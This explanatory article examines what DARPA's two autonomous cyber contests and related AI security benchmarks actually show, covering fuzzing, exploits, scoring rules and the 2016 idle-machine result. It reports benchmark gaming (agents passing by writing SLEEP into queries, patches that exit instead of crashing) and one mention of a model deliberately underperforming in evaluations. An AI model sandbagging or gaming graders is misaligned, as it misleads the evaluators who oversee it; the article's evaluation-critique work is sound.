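# Prize competitions as evidence of autonomous offensive and defensive cyber capability

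## What the contests are and how they work

A cyber prize competition is a computer security contest whose organiser publishes the tasks and scoring rule in advance and pays the highest scorers. In some of these contests, competitors submit a program that must find, demonstrate and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The two best-known contests of this kind were the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), both run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds speculative research. Governments, companies and researchers cite the results as evidence of how well such programs can attack or defend real systems. Whether the results support that use depends on details that a headline score omits, including what counts as a flaw and what counts as finding one.

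### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a program asks for a user's name and reserves sixteen bytes of memory for the answer, enough for sixteen letters. If the programmer forgot to check the length and somebody sends two hundred letters, the first sixteen fill the reserved space and the other 184 overwrite whatever the program stored next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. It is one of the oldest kinds of security flaw, and it now occurs mainly in software written in languages such as C, which leave the length check to the programmer. Java does the check itself and stops with an error if the input is too long, so Java programs tend to have other kinds of flaws, such as letting an outsider open a private file.

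A person can find the overflow by reading the code and noticing the missing check. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail, and it requires no understanding of the code. A fuzzer starts from a few ordinary inputs, alters them at random (by doubling a stretch or deleting a character, for example) and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the program. Eventually one variant runs well past sixteen letters and triggers the overflow.

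In practice, the code that reads the name may sit deep inside a large program, behind a network connection and a login screen, so nearly every random input would fail before reaching it. Developers therefore write a harness, a small program that passes test inputs straight to the code they want to test. They also add a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that halts the program as soon as it writes outside its own space, because an overrun of a byte or two may otherwise do no visible damage. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report of the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, puts the number of vulnerabilities the service has found since 2016 at more than 10,000. DARPA built that contest on OSS-Fuzz projects and their harnesses. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest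 by a group that includes several members of the winning team, counts one harness for some target projects and 55 for another. A fuzzer that relies on harnesses will never find the overflow if none of them leads to the code that reads the name.

Random alteration also gets stuck. Suppose the program reads the name only when the message opens with a particular eight-byte code, and compares all eight bytes at once. A random guess gets through once in 2<sup>64</sup> (about 18 billion billion) tries. Symbolic execution avoids this problem by treating the input as an unknown, collecting the conditions that the code places on it, and solving for a value that meets them all. Entrants in 2016 paired it with fuzzing. By 2025, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could often read the code and write down the eight bytes. Zhang and colleagues found that six of the seven finalists in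 the AI Cyber Challenge used language models to produce starting inputs for their fuzzers.

The two-hundred-letter input, saved to a file, is a proof of vulnerability. Anyone can feed it to the program and watch the program fail. Organisers like such proofs because a computer can check them in seconds, whereas tools that only scan code for suspicious patterns raise many false alarms. In the AI Cyber Challenge, any input that caused abnormal behaviour, such as a crash, was enough, which is a lower bar than the word "proof" may suggest. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) set much the same bar for the qualifying round of the earlier contest, calling for inputs that "activate a software flaw, crash or fault."

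An exploit goes further and makes the program do what the attacker wants. The program typically stores a return address near the sixteen bytes, which tells the processor where to continue after reading the name. An attacker who works out the distance to that address can write the long name so that part of it replaces the address with one the attacker chose, and the processor goes there instead. Modern systems make this hard. Many shuffle the layout of memory at every start, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write, and many place a secret value in front of the return address and shut the program down if that value has changed. Getting past these defences often requires a second flaw that leaks the missing information. Many crashes never become exploits, and a working exploit is only one part of an attack on an organisation, since the attacker still has to reach the program, avoid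 notice and find something worth taking.

The repair, or patch, can be one line of code that rejects names longer than sixteen letters. Bad patches are just as easy to write. One could stop the crash by deleting the question about the user's name, but the program would no longer do its job. Another could block only the exact input that the fuzzer found, so other long names would still trigger the bug. A judge therefore has to rerun the proof, check that the program still works, and preferably read the change. Kim and colleagues explain that patches in the AI Cyber Challenge could not alter the harness or the functional tests, and that people assessed the patches by hand after the contest.

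If the program's maintainers did not know about the overflow when somebody found it, the flaw was a zero-day, so called because they had had zero days to fix it. Most flaws in contests are new to the contestants but are not zero-days, because the organisers plant them in order to know the right answers.

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves or repairs flaws without human help during the contest. In a press release about a result, "autonomous" refers only to that period. The Cyber Grand Challenge rules barred human assistance "in any cyber reasoning processes," including reverse engineering and writing patches, and DARPA could disqualify teams that broke them. The rules did allow specialists to spend months beforehand building each system with the published rules in mind.

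### Capture the flag

These contests grew out of capture the flag (CTF), a hobby in which hackers break into systems built for the purpose. Each successful break-in gives them a secret string of text, the flag, which they submit for points. The first widely recognised CTF took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and events now run all year at universities, companies and military academies.

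The contests take two main forms. In one, often called jeopardy-style after the television quiz, teams work through a list of separate tasks in any order. A task might consist of the name-reading program running on a server, with the flag in a file on the same machine. Crashing the program earns nothing, so the team must exploit the overflow well enough to read the file. The task doesn't change while the team works on it, and no opponent attacks the team in return.

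In the attack-defence format, every team receives the same set of flawed services and has to keep its own copy running while attacking the other teams' copies. The first team to find a flaw can use it against all its rivals, but it also has to patch its own copy, and it loses points if the patch interrupts the service. The score therefore depends on timing and the choice of what to repair, as well as technical skill. The Cyber Grand Challenge final used this format, with machines in place of the teams. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each system worked alone on material from the organisers and did not attack the others.

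### Why an agency offers a prize

An agency that offers a prize announces a problem and pays for work that somebody has already done, as the US General Services Administration (GSA) explains in its guide *Prize competitions*. The losers bear their own costs. Under a contract or a grant, the agency instead picks an organisation first and pays it as the work proceeds.

Two laws have given DARPA the power to award prizes. Congress granted the first authority specifically to DARPA in 1999 and extended it to the military departments in 2006. It is now codified as *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. DARPA's first prize contests, starting with a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, came before the second law, the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. That act gave the head of every federal agency outside the legislative branch a general power to award prizes, now codified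 as *Prize competitions* (section 3719 of Title 15). Both cyber challenges ran under this general law, which DARPA cited in its 2014 rules and in *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024).

*Federal Prize Competitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) summarises the purposes that the general law recognises for prize contests. A contest may reward the solution of a well-defined problem, bring out a broad range of ideas, encourage participants to learn new skills, or do anything else that the head of the agency considers likely to stimulate innovation and advance the agency's mission. Measuring how capable a technology has become is not among the listed purposes, although people later quote contest results as evidence of this. White House officials did, however, count among the benefits of prizes that a contest can give a field clear measures of success.

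The main argument for offering a prize instead of a contract is that it attracts a wider range of entrants. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote in *Implementation of Federal Prize Authority* (2015) that the Cyber Grand Challenge had drawn 104 registered teams, including universities, small businesses and individuals, most of whom had never worked with the Defense Department. It added that the contest would prompt a large research effort at relatively low cost. OSTP (2014) had made a stronger claim about a DARPA contest for radios that share crowded frequencies, saying that ordinary contracts and grants could not have made it possible. These are the sponsors' own accounts, and the Congressional Research Service found only limited information on how well federal prizes work. DARPA also used its usual selection method for part of the Cyber Grand Challenge, funding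 a group of teams chosen for their written proposals alongside the open entrants.

DARPA also openly cites publicity as a reason to hold contests. A list its leadership compiled in 2017, which appears in Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*, includes public attention that can help recruiting, inform Congress and "enhance the DARPA 'brand'." The same article gives five questions DARPA uses to decide whether a problem suits a contest, including whether there are clear metrics of success. Organizers need such metrics to name a winner, but this criterion makes problems that are hard to score less likely to become contests. Staying hidden in a company's network for a month, for example, is harder to score than causing a crash.

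Entry rules also limit who a ranking can include. Under the general law, only US citizens, permanent residents and firms based in the United States can win, though DARPA let people of any nationality join a team. Government bodies could not enter, nor could the companies collaborating with DARPA on the AI Cyber Challenge. The rankings therefore leave out intelligence agencies and several leading AI developers, which are among the most likely to have stronger tools.

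### The two DARPA challenges

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013. A qualifying round on 3 June 2015 reduced the 104 registered teams to seven finalists, whose systems competed for eleven hours in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The targets were programs written for the contest. The systems received them as binaries, the machine code that a processor runs, without the far more readable source code that programmers write. The programs ran on DECREE, an experimental operating system much simpler than those on ordinary computers. Each system had to defend its own copies of the programs, keep them working and send proofs of vulnerability against the other six systems' copies. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh start-up ForAllSecure, won the $2 million top prize. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second, and Mechanical Phish, from the university hacking group Shellphish, came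 third.

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge on 9 August 2023 and later ran it jointly with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, its counterpart for medical research. Seven of the 42 entrants advanced from a semifinal in August 2024 to the final. Kim and colleagues date the final's scored round to 26 June 2025. The targets were real open-source projects in C and Java, including the web-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers supplied the source code and had planted most of the flaws. Some tasks required a system to search a whole project for flaws, and others only to find flaws that a recent change had introduced. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and Zhang and colleagues give each team's allowance as $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems used models from mid-2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus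 4. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the top prize of $4 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The security firms Trail of Bits and Theori took second and third place.

From the start, the sponsors expected the contests to measure capability as well as pick a winner. OSTP wrote that the Cyber Grand Challenge would let the Defense Department "measure the real-world efficacy of unmanned cyber capabilities," using a kind of rating that the field already accepted for human experts. A system that finds an overflow in curl has done real work, whether or not there is a prize for it. But a person who wins at capture the flag also has abilities that the contest never scores, such as noticing that a task makes no sense or learning an unfamiliar system in an afternoon.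 A program that specialists have built around one scoring rule may have none of these. It is therefore unclear whether a high score predicts how a system will perform outside the contest or mainly shows skill at the contest.

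## Decide which claim a result is meant to support

A contest score can be good evidence for one conclusion and nearly worthless for another, so it helps to write the conclusion out as a full sentence before looking at the score. Suppose a press release announces that an autonomous system found 40 of the 60 flaws that the organisers had planted. Readers might draw any of five claims from it:

- Existence: software can find flaws of this kind without human help.
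- Ranking: this system is better at finding them than the runner-up.
- Rate: the system finds about two thirds of the flaws in a program.
- Cost: it finds them for a few hundred dollars each.
- Inability: software cannot yet find the flaws that every entrant missed.

One confirmed success is enough to establish the existence claim, but failures in a single contest can't establish the inability claim, however many there are. A contest provides only part of the evidence needed for claims about ranking, rate and cost.

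### Validity

Psychologists worked out most of the vocabulary for this problem, because they also have to decide what a test score means. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to study predictive validity. The tester gives the test, later measures the performance that matters (the criterion) in the same people, and calculates the correlation between the two. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because the scores predict something he does care about. For a cyber reasoning system, the criterion might be the number of genuine flaws it finds in a company's code over the following year. A contest can't supply that number, because someone has to collect it afterwards.

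Construct validity matters when a tester wants to measure an underlying attribute, such as anxiety or "offensive cyber capability," and no single criterion is adequate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating. Before calling the test a measure of anxiety, the tester should also check that scores correlate with other signs of anxiety and not with rival explanations, such as academic ambition. Likewise, a contest score measures offensive capability only if high scorers also do well at other kinds of offensive work and their success isn't explained by something else, such as months of practice with the contest's file formats.

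Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Whether the AI Cyber Challenge was a valid test therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Messick names two general threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability being measured, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Scores can also reflect things unrelated to that ability (construct-irrelevant variance), raising or lowering them. For example, a misconfigured tool makes a hacking task harder, while a flag left in a readable file makes it easier.

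Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turns this into a procedure: write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, then look for evidence on its most doubtful assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides the reasoning into four inferences. For the AI Cyber Challenge they would run as follows:

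1. Scoring: an input that crashes Wireshark earns points, on the assumption that the crash comes from a real flaw.
2. Generalisation: the points reflect how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: performance on such tasks reflects performance on ordinary software, under ordinary working conditions.
4. Implications: somebody acts on the result, for example by buying the system or restricting access to a model.

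Claiming that a program can crash Wireshark requires only the scoring inference, while claiming that hospitals should rely on the program requires all four inferences. The contest gives direct evidence mainly for the scoring inference.

Papers introducing AI benchmarks often leave this reasoning out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, chosen from the proceedings of six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who read the same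 paper agreed only moderately, so some of these classifications are a matter of judgement. Still, the AI Cyber Challenge looks better than the typical benchmark in this sample in at least two ways, because it used real codebases and its published rules specified what earned points.

### Showing that something can be done

One success is enough for an existence claim, provided it is a success at the thing claimed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions for this. Task validity means an agent (an AI model that works through many steps with tools) can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means the grader records a success if and only if the agent really completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome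 validity. In one benchmark, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline customer-service tasks.

The most relevant case is CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. One standard attack makes a database pause and extracts information from the length of the delays. The grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This mistake inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

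CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in open-source projects, is closer to the AI Cyber Challenge because it also scores inputs that crash a program. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the vulnerable code, and it passes if its input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined whether the crashes came from the flaws described in the tasks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 model passed 85.3% of the tasks. Ding and Wu attributed 89 of the model's 1,286 passes to other flaws and found too little evidence to judge ten more. Excluding those 99 passes lowers the pass rate to 78.8%. In one task, the target was a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a text-rendering library, reads a certain table in a font file. The model's input crashed a different part of the library, and it passed because the repaired version also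 happened to fix that part.

Whether the HarfBuzz crash should count depends on the claim. The model found an input that triggers a defect in real code, which is enough to show that it can crash a program. The crash should not count toward a measure of how often the model can reproduce a reported flaw.

Flags can also mislead, because a model can capture one without exploiting anything. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step records of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. They found a working exploit in the record for only 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. The models did not necessarily cheat to get the rest. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 and recalled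 only nine from its training. In other cases the model came across the flag on the target machine without having to break anything. For an existence claim, then, a single documented success, with its input, target and effect, is better evidence than a total number of flags.

### Ranking the entrants

A fair ranking requires the same tasks and resources for everyone, and enough repetition to rule out luck. Contests usually do well on the first requirement. In each contest, DARPA gave all seven finalists the same targets, and in 2025 it also gave them the same budget. But each finalist had only one scored run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost-aware comparison of security agents, ran every challenge three times and averaged the results. That is easy with 39 small challenges but much harder with a final that lasts 143 hours.

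A ranking also depends on how the organisers weight different kinds of work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch earned three to six points and a proof of vulnerability earned one or two. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted points to reflect the developer time a submission would save, which makes sense for a contest about defence. Someone ranking the systems by how dangerous they would be as attack tools would ignore the patches and might get a different order.

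Changing what counts as success can reorder entrants without any new runs. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags backed by a demonstrated exploit, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. It was 0.88 on one benchmark and -0.06 on another, where the original ranking was essentially no help in predicting the new one. With only six models, a few swapped places can change the correlation a lot, and the same is true of a contest with seven finalists.

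If one system wins two separate contests, the second win may add little evidence when both contests use the same format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks for supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. In an analysis of three groups of benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). These were all single-turn tests, so the figures may not carry over to systems that work for days. Even so, two contests that both score crashing inputs could agree because of their format, so a contest that scored something else would be a better check.

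### Rates and costs

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many chances to succeed there were. Planted flaws make this possible. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge knew that its scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws, whereas nobody knows how many flaws remain in ordinary software. But they made most of the 63 by hand, modelling them on past flaws, rather than drawing them at random from those that programmers actually leave behind. The tasks therefore lack what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity, which requires a systematic sample of the universe of cases the tester cares about. Most AI benchmarks have the same problem, and Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of them.

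Even a perfect random sample of 63 flaws would leave a wide margin of error. If a system found half of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 38% to 62%.

Some of the tasks may also be faulty. Ding and Wu classed 22.4% of CyberGym's tasks as inconsistent, for instance because the description pointed to the wrong flaw or the "repaired" program still contained the flaw it was supposed to fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in July 2026 after an audit estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. Scores also depend on which tasks are chosen. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a 2026 study by Lee, Bae and Yun, in which agents solved 14.4% of a widely reused set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions.

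People often mistake evidence that a system can do a task for evidence of how often it succeeds. Bean and colleagues cite Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their trials many times and found that their best scores came from answers the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any given try. That may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry, but a hospital that wants its software free of flaws needs a high success rate.

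A cost claim must account for everything spent to get the useful results, including failed attempts, building the system and the time people spend checking its output. The AI Cyber Challenge's combined allowance of $135,000 per team capped running costs in the final, but it didn't cover the earlier engineering of the systems. Research papers also differ in which costs they count. *Beyond Success Rate* treats an agent's tools as free. Milner and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached $3 of model time and counted it as a failure, so their success rates are for attempts capped at $3.

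### Offence and defence in the two contests

A working exploit is only one step in an attack on an organisation, and most tests cover little of the rest. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that in a typical capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers have chosen the target, the player knows it has a flaw, and nobody is actively defending it. The survey concludes that success at individual steps does not reliably predict success at a whole attack. According to *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a captured flag or a crash also does not show whether the attacker could keep access after the owner reconfigures the system.

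The two DARPA contests covered different parts of the problem. The 2016 final required working exploits, which are closer to a real attack than a crash is, but only against purpose-built programs on DECREE. The 2025 final used real open-source projects, but triggering a fault was enough. Even together, the results don't show that machines can exploit real software on their own, because neither contest required working exploits against real software. Neither contest scored an autonomous attack on a live, defended network.

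The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge is stronger evidence about defence. *Direction for Detection*, by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, surveys 87 influential papers on using machine learning to find software flaws. In 86% of them, the task was only to classify code as vulnerable or not, and 63% examined a single function at a time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) lists similar gaps in defensive benchmarks, including a lack of whole-project tests and too few checks that a patched program still works. The AI Cyber Challenge did better on both. Sixteen of its 48 scored tasks covered entire projects, and patches had to preserve the program's functions. The systems also had to judge 13 warnings from code-scanning tools, five of which were false alarms. The contest did not score installing patches on machines in use or detecting intruders.

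| Claim | Evidence needed | Cyber Grand Challenge final (2016) | AI Cyber Challenge final (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something can be done at all | One confirmed success at exactly that thing | Yes, for exploiting and patching contest programs on DECREE | Yes, for triggering and patching flaws in real C and Java projects |
| System A is better than B | Equal conditions, repeated runs, and scoring that fits the claim | An order for seven systems in one match against each other | An order for seven systems in one scored run, with more points for patches than for proofs |
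| A system succeeds at a certain rate | A known number of sound tasks, fairly sampled | A rate on contest programs only | A rate on 63 mostly hand-made flaws |
| It does so at a certain cost | All spending, including failures, preparation and checking | Little: eleven hours of running time after long preparation | A limit of $135,000 per team for the final, without preparation |
| Something cannot yet be done | Many strong attempts by the best systems, with the causes of failure known | No | No |

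### Reading a lower bound as a ceiling

People most often go wrong on the last row of the table. A contest result is a lower bound on what these entrants could do with the time and money they had. It is a mistake to treat the best score as the most that such systems can do, or a task that every entrant failed as beyond their ability.

Sometimes a capability is missing from the results because the entrants never tried to demonstrate it. The 2025 finalists submitted no working exploits against curl because the rules offered no points for them, so the results do not show whether their systems could have written any. The contest also did not test organisations excluded by its entry rules, or any language model newer than mid-2025.

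Entrants can fail tasks they attempted for reasons unrelated to skill. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that tool-use errors account for upwards of half of the failed tasks in many evaluations. It also describes tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on science questions. Grading errors can lower scores too. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, which lowered a leading agent's measured score by 28 percentage points. Ding and Wu identified 20 inputs that triggered the right flaw but earned no credit because the supposedly repaired program also crashed.

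A system can fail repeatedly by chance at an attack it is able to carry out. Suppose it has a one-in-twenty chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. It would fail forty times in a row about 13% of the time, and an evaluator who saw those failures might well conclude that it cannot carry out the attack. Over a hundred tries, the same system would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

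To show that a model cannot do a task, evaluators need serious elicitation, which is work on tools, prompts and tuning to draw out the most the model can do. They also need to run many attempts and read the records of the failures to find out what went wrong. This matters most when an assessor wants to use a low score to show that a model falls below a risk threshold. Even a careful finding covers only the models and tools tested, and evaluators have to repeat the work when better ones appear.

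## Compare the scores with doing nothing: the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Mayhem won the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge with 270,042 points. The scoring rule gave systems many points for leaving their software alone, so a machine that connected to the contest network and did nothing else would have scored about 258,000. That would probably have been enough for third place and a $750,000 prize.

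DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) presented the final as the end of "an intensive three-year push to spark a revolution in automated cyber defense." The next day, DARPA (2016) confirmed the winner from audited results. An audit can show that the organisers added up the points correctly, but readers need the scoring rule to understand what a point was worth.

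### The scoring rule

Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds among the seven systems. In nearly every round, 15 of the flawed programs, called services, counted towards the score.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the rule that they designed for the contest. For each service in each round, a system earned:

availability × security × evaluation × 100

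- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It depended on how many functional tests the service passed and how much extra time and memory it used, whichever result was worse. Up to 5% extra time or memory cost nothing.
- Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system exploited on that service, so it ran from 1 to 2.

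An exploit counted only if it either crashed the program with values the attacker and referee had agreed on beforehand or read four bytes from a secret page of memory.

Suppose one of the services is the program that reads a user's name into sixteen bytes. A system that leaves it alone earns 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points in each round that no rival exploits it. Once a rival has a working exploit, security drops to 1 and the idle system earns 100. A system that keeps its own copy running at full speed, blocks every attack and exploits all six rivals earns the maximum, 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400. An idle system could therefore earn half the maximum as long as its rivals were poor attackers.

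A system that patched a service scored zero on it for one round, while its rivals could download the new version and look for flaws. The organisers wanted the lost round to imitate the harm of taking a real service offline. The patched version might also run more slowly. In an example from Shellphish's DEF CON slides (2016), a patched service with an availability of 0.8 earns 160 points a round when nobody breaks in, compared with 200 for the unpatched original.

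### What an idle machine would have scored

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) uses the match data to estimate the score of an idle entrant, called Team NOP after the processor instruction that does nothing. The estimate, 255,678 points, assumes that once any system had exploited a service, Team NOP would have been open to attack on that service in every later round. A separate calculation from DARPA's round-by-round files counted a service as exploited only in rounds when an exploit succeeded against at least one team, and gave 258,500 points. Both totals are higher than the score of Shellphish's own system, Mechanical Phish, which came third.

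| Entrant | Points | Distance from an idle 258,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless play | 568,800 | +310,300 |
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Idle, round-by-round estimate | 258,500 | 0 |
| Idle, Shellphish's estimate | 255,678 | −2,822 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

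Five of the seven finalists finished below both idle estimates. Mayhem's score was less than 4% of the way from idle to the flawless score of 568,800. No system could have reached that score, because a new service always ran for at least a round before anyone could attack it.

Mayhem provides a check on these calculations because it broke down during the match. Nighswander, a member of the Mayhem team, put the start of the trouble at around round 30 in *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017). Shellphish found that Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, and for roughly the last 30 rounds it did nothing. By round 35 it led an idle machine by about 11,900 points. From round 71 to round 94 it scored exactly what an idle machine would have scored. Over the last 48 rounds, it scored 99.7% of the calculated idle total, which was still more than every rival except Xandra scored.

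The idle totals are still estimates. Some systems may have held back exploits because their rivals had already patched, and those exploits would have worked on an idle machine. Shellphish doubts that this happened often, since Mayhem patched only ten programs and so remained open to attack. Rivals could also have earned up to 33 points from each successful exploit against an idle machine, perhaps enough over a whole match for one of them to overtake it.

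Another weakness of the 258,500 estimate is that it assumes perfect availability. Shellphish compared the first-round availability of services that nobody had yet been able to patch. The scores should have been identical, but they averaged 0.9985 for Jima and 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. An idle machine with the same availability as Mechanical Phish would have ended near 254,000 points, just behind Mechanical Phish. Third place is therefore likely but not certain for an idle machine, though a finish in the middle of the field is much harder to doubt.

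### Why patching lost points

Price and colleagues report that rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services in the final. Every patch to the other 62 lost points for no benefit.

Shellphish wrongly assumed that about the same share of programs would crash in the final as in the qualifying round, where systems had crashed about 70% of them. The team therefore had Mechanical Phish patch every program once, as early as possible. The system produced patches for 78 services, then had to withdraw ten that broke the program and seven that slowed it too much. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost around 17,000 points from the downtime alone.

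The team then recalculated its score under other strategies, using the same exploits each time. If Mechanical Phish had never patched anything, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service only after launching its own exploit there, in case a rival copied the exploit, it would have scored 271,506 and won. On these figures, poorly timed patches cost Shellphish $1.25 million, the difference between the first and third prizes.

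By other measures, Mechanical Phish was strong. It captured 402 flags from 15 services, more than any other system, and rivals broke into fewer of its services than any other system's. A system that scores lower than an idle one may therefore be capable but have bad tactics. Mayhem's builders understood the incentives better. Brumley, who headed the company behind Mayhem, recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that when a patch added more than 5% overhead, it could be better to keep running the original buggy program.

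Good patches could still have improved on an idle machine's score. That machine would have scored 284,400 if nobody had exploited anything, so all the exploits in the match together lowered its score by only about 26,000 points. A system that never attacked but detected every break-in and responded with a flawless patch would have beaten Mayhem. Even if it had lost 400 points on each of the 20 exploited services before the patch took effect, it would have scored about 276,000. No finalist managed this. Shellphish thought patching in response to attacks was the best strategy in principle but found it very difficult to detect when an exploit had succeeded.

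Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues that nobody should judge DARPA or the contest by the Team NOP result, because scoring systems are very hard to design and the outcome was a coincidence of the scores that teams happened to achieve. That is partly right. The scoring rule shows that an idle machine earns 100 or 200 points per service, and the organisers work through that case in their own article, but they could not have known how few services the systems would exploit. If rivals had exploited every service in every round, the idle total would have been 142,200. The idle machine's good result can therefore count as a sign of how hard the problem was and how unfinished the systems were, and the organisers had good reason to reward systems that could both attack and patch. This is a fair defence of the game, but it does not support using the totals as a measure of skill.

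### The qualifying round and the clean exit

In the qualifying round of June 2015, a system that did nothing scored zero. Each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. The organisers then ran reference attacks, written by the programs' authors, against every patched program. A system that blocked none of the attacks on a program got no points for it. A perfect patch earned 2 points, or 4 if the system also crashed the original program, but a system that only attacked got nothing.

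The organisers dropped the reference attacks for the final because they expected the systems to keep changing their programs, which would probably make attacks written for the original versions fail. Price and colleagues later wrote that keeping the reference attacks might have given the finalists more reason to patch and better shown how well they could do it.

A test can give idle entrants a zero and still be flawed. In the qualifier, any crash counted as an exploit, so a program that could no longer crash counted as secure. Shellphish looked through the published patches and found that at least one of the teams that qualified had replaced each crashing instruction its system found with a command to exit. In the name-reading program, an attacker could still knock the service offline with a two-hundred-letter name, but the team would earn defence points because the program exited instead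 of crashing.

Shellphish admits to using a more careful version of the same idea. Its tool CGrex made a program exit only when an instruction was about to touch memory that it should not. Another tool, Fidget, could insert thousands of bytes of unused space beside a program's variables, because the team reasoned that no attacker would send hundreds of bytes more than a crash required. Both tools worked partly because the organisers had fixed their attacks in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the patches.

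The ranking could also understate a system's ability. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that, of the 131 programs, the company's system found flaws in 65 and rewrote 94, yet it finished ninth, two places short of the final. The company blamed the low score on a "fatal flaw" in its system.

### Was the final score noise?

Chris Eagle, one of the designers of the scoring rule, discussed the results in April 2017 on the security mailing list Dailydave, in a thread headed *DARPA CGC Recap*. Besides the figure of 20 services out of 82, he reported that systems had found unintended flaws in at least five of the 20. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, like the one in the name-reading program. In his opinion, only one successful exploit had legitimately corrupted the heap, the memory that a program allocates while it runs. Stortz (2017) objected that DARPA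 had released neither the operating-system kernel used in the final nor the code that measured the scores, which ruled out a lot of analysis. Eagle agreed that nobody could repeat the performance measurements without that code, but pointed out that most of the successful exploits would still run on publicly available virtual machines.

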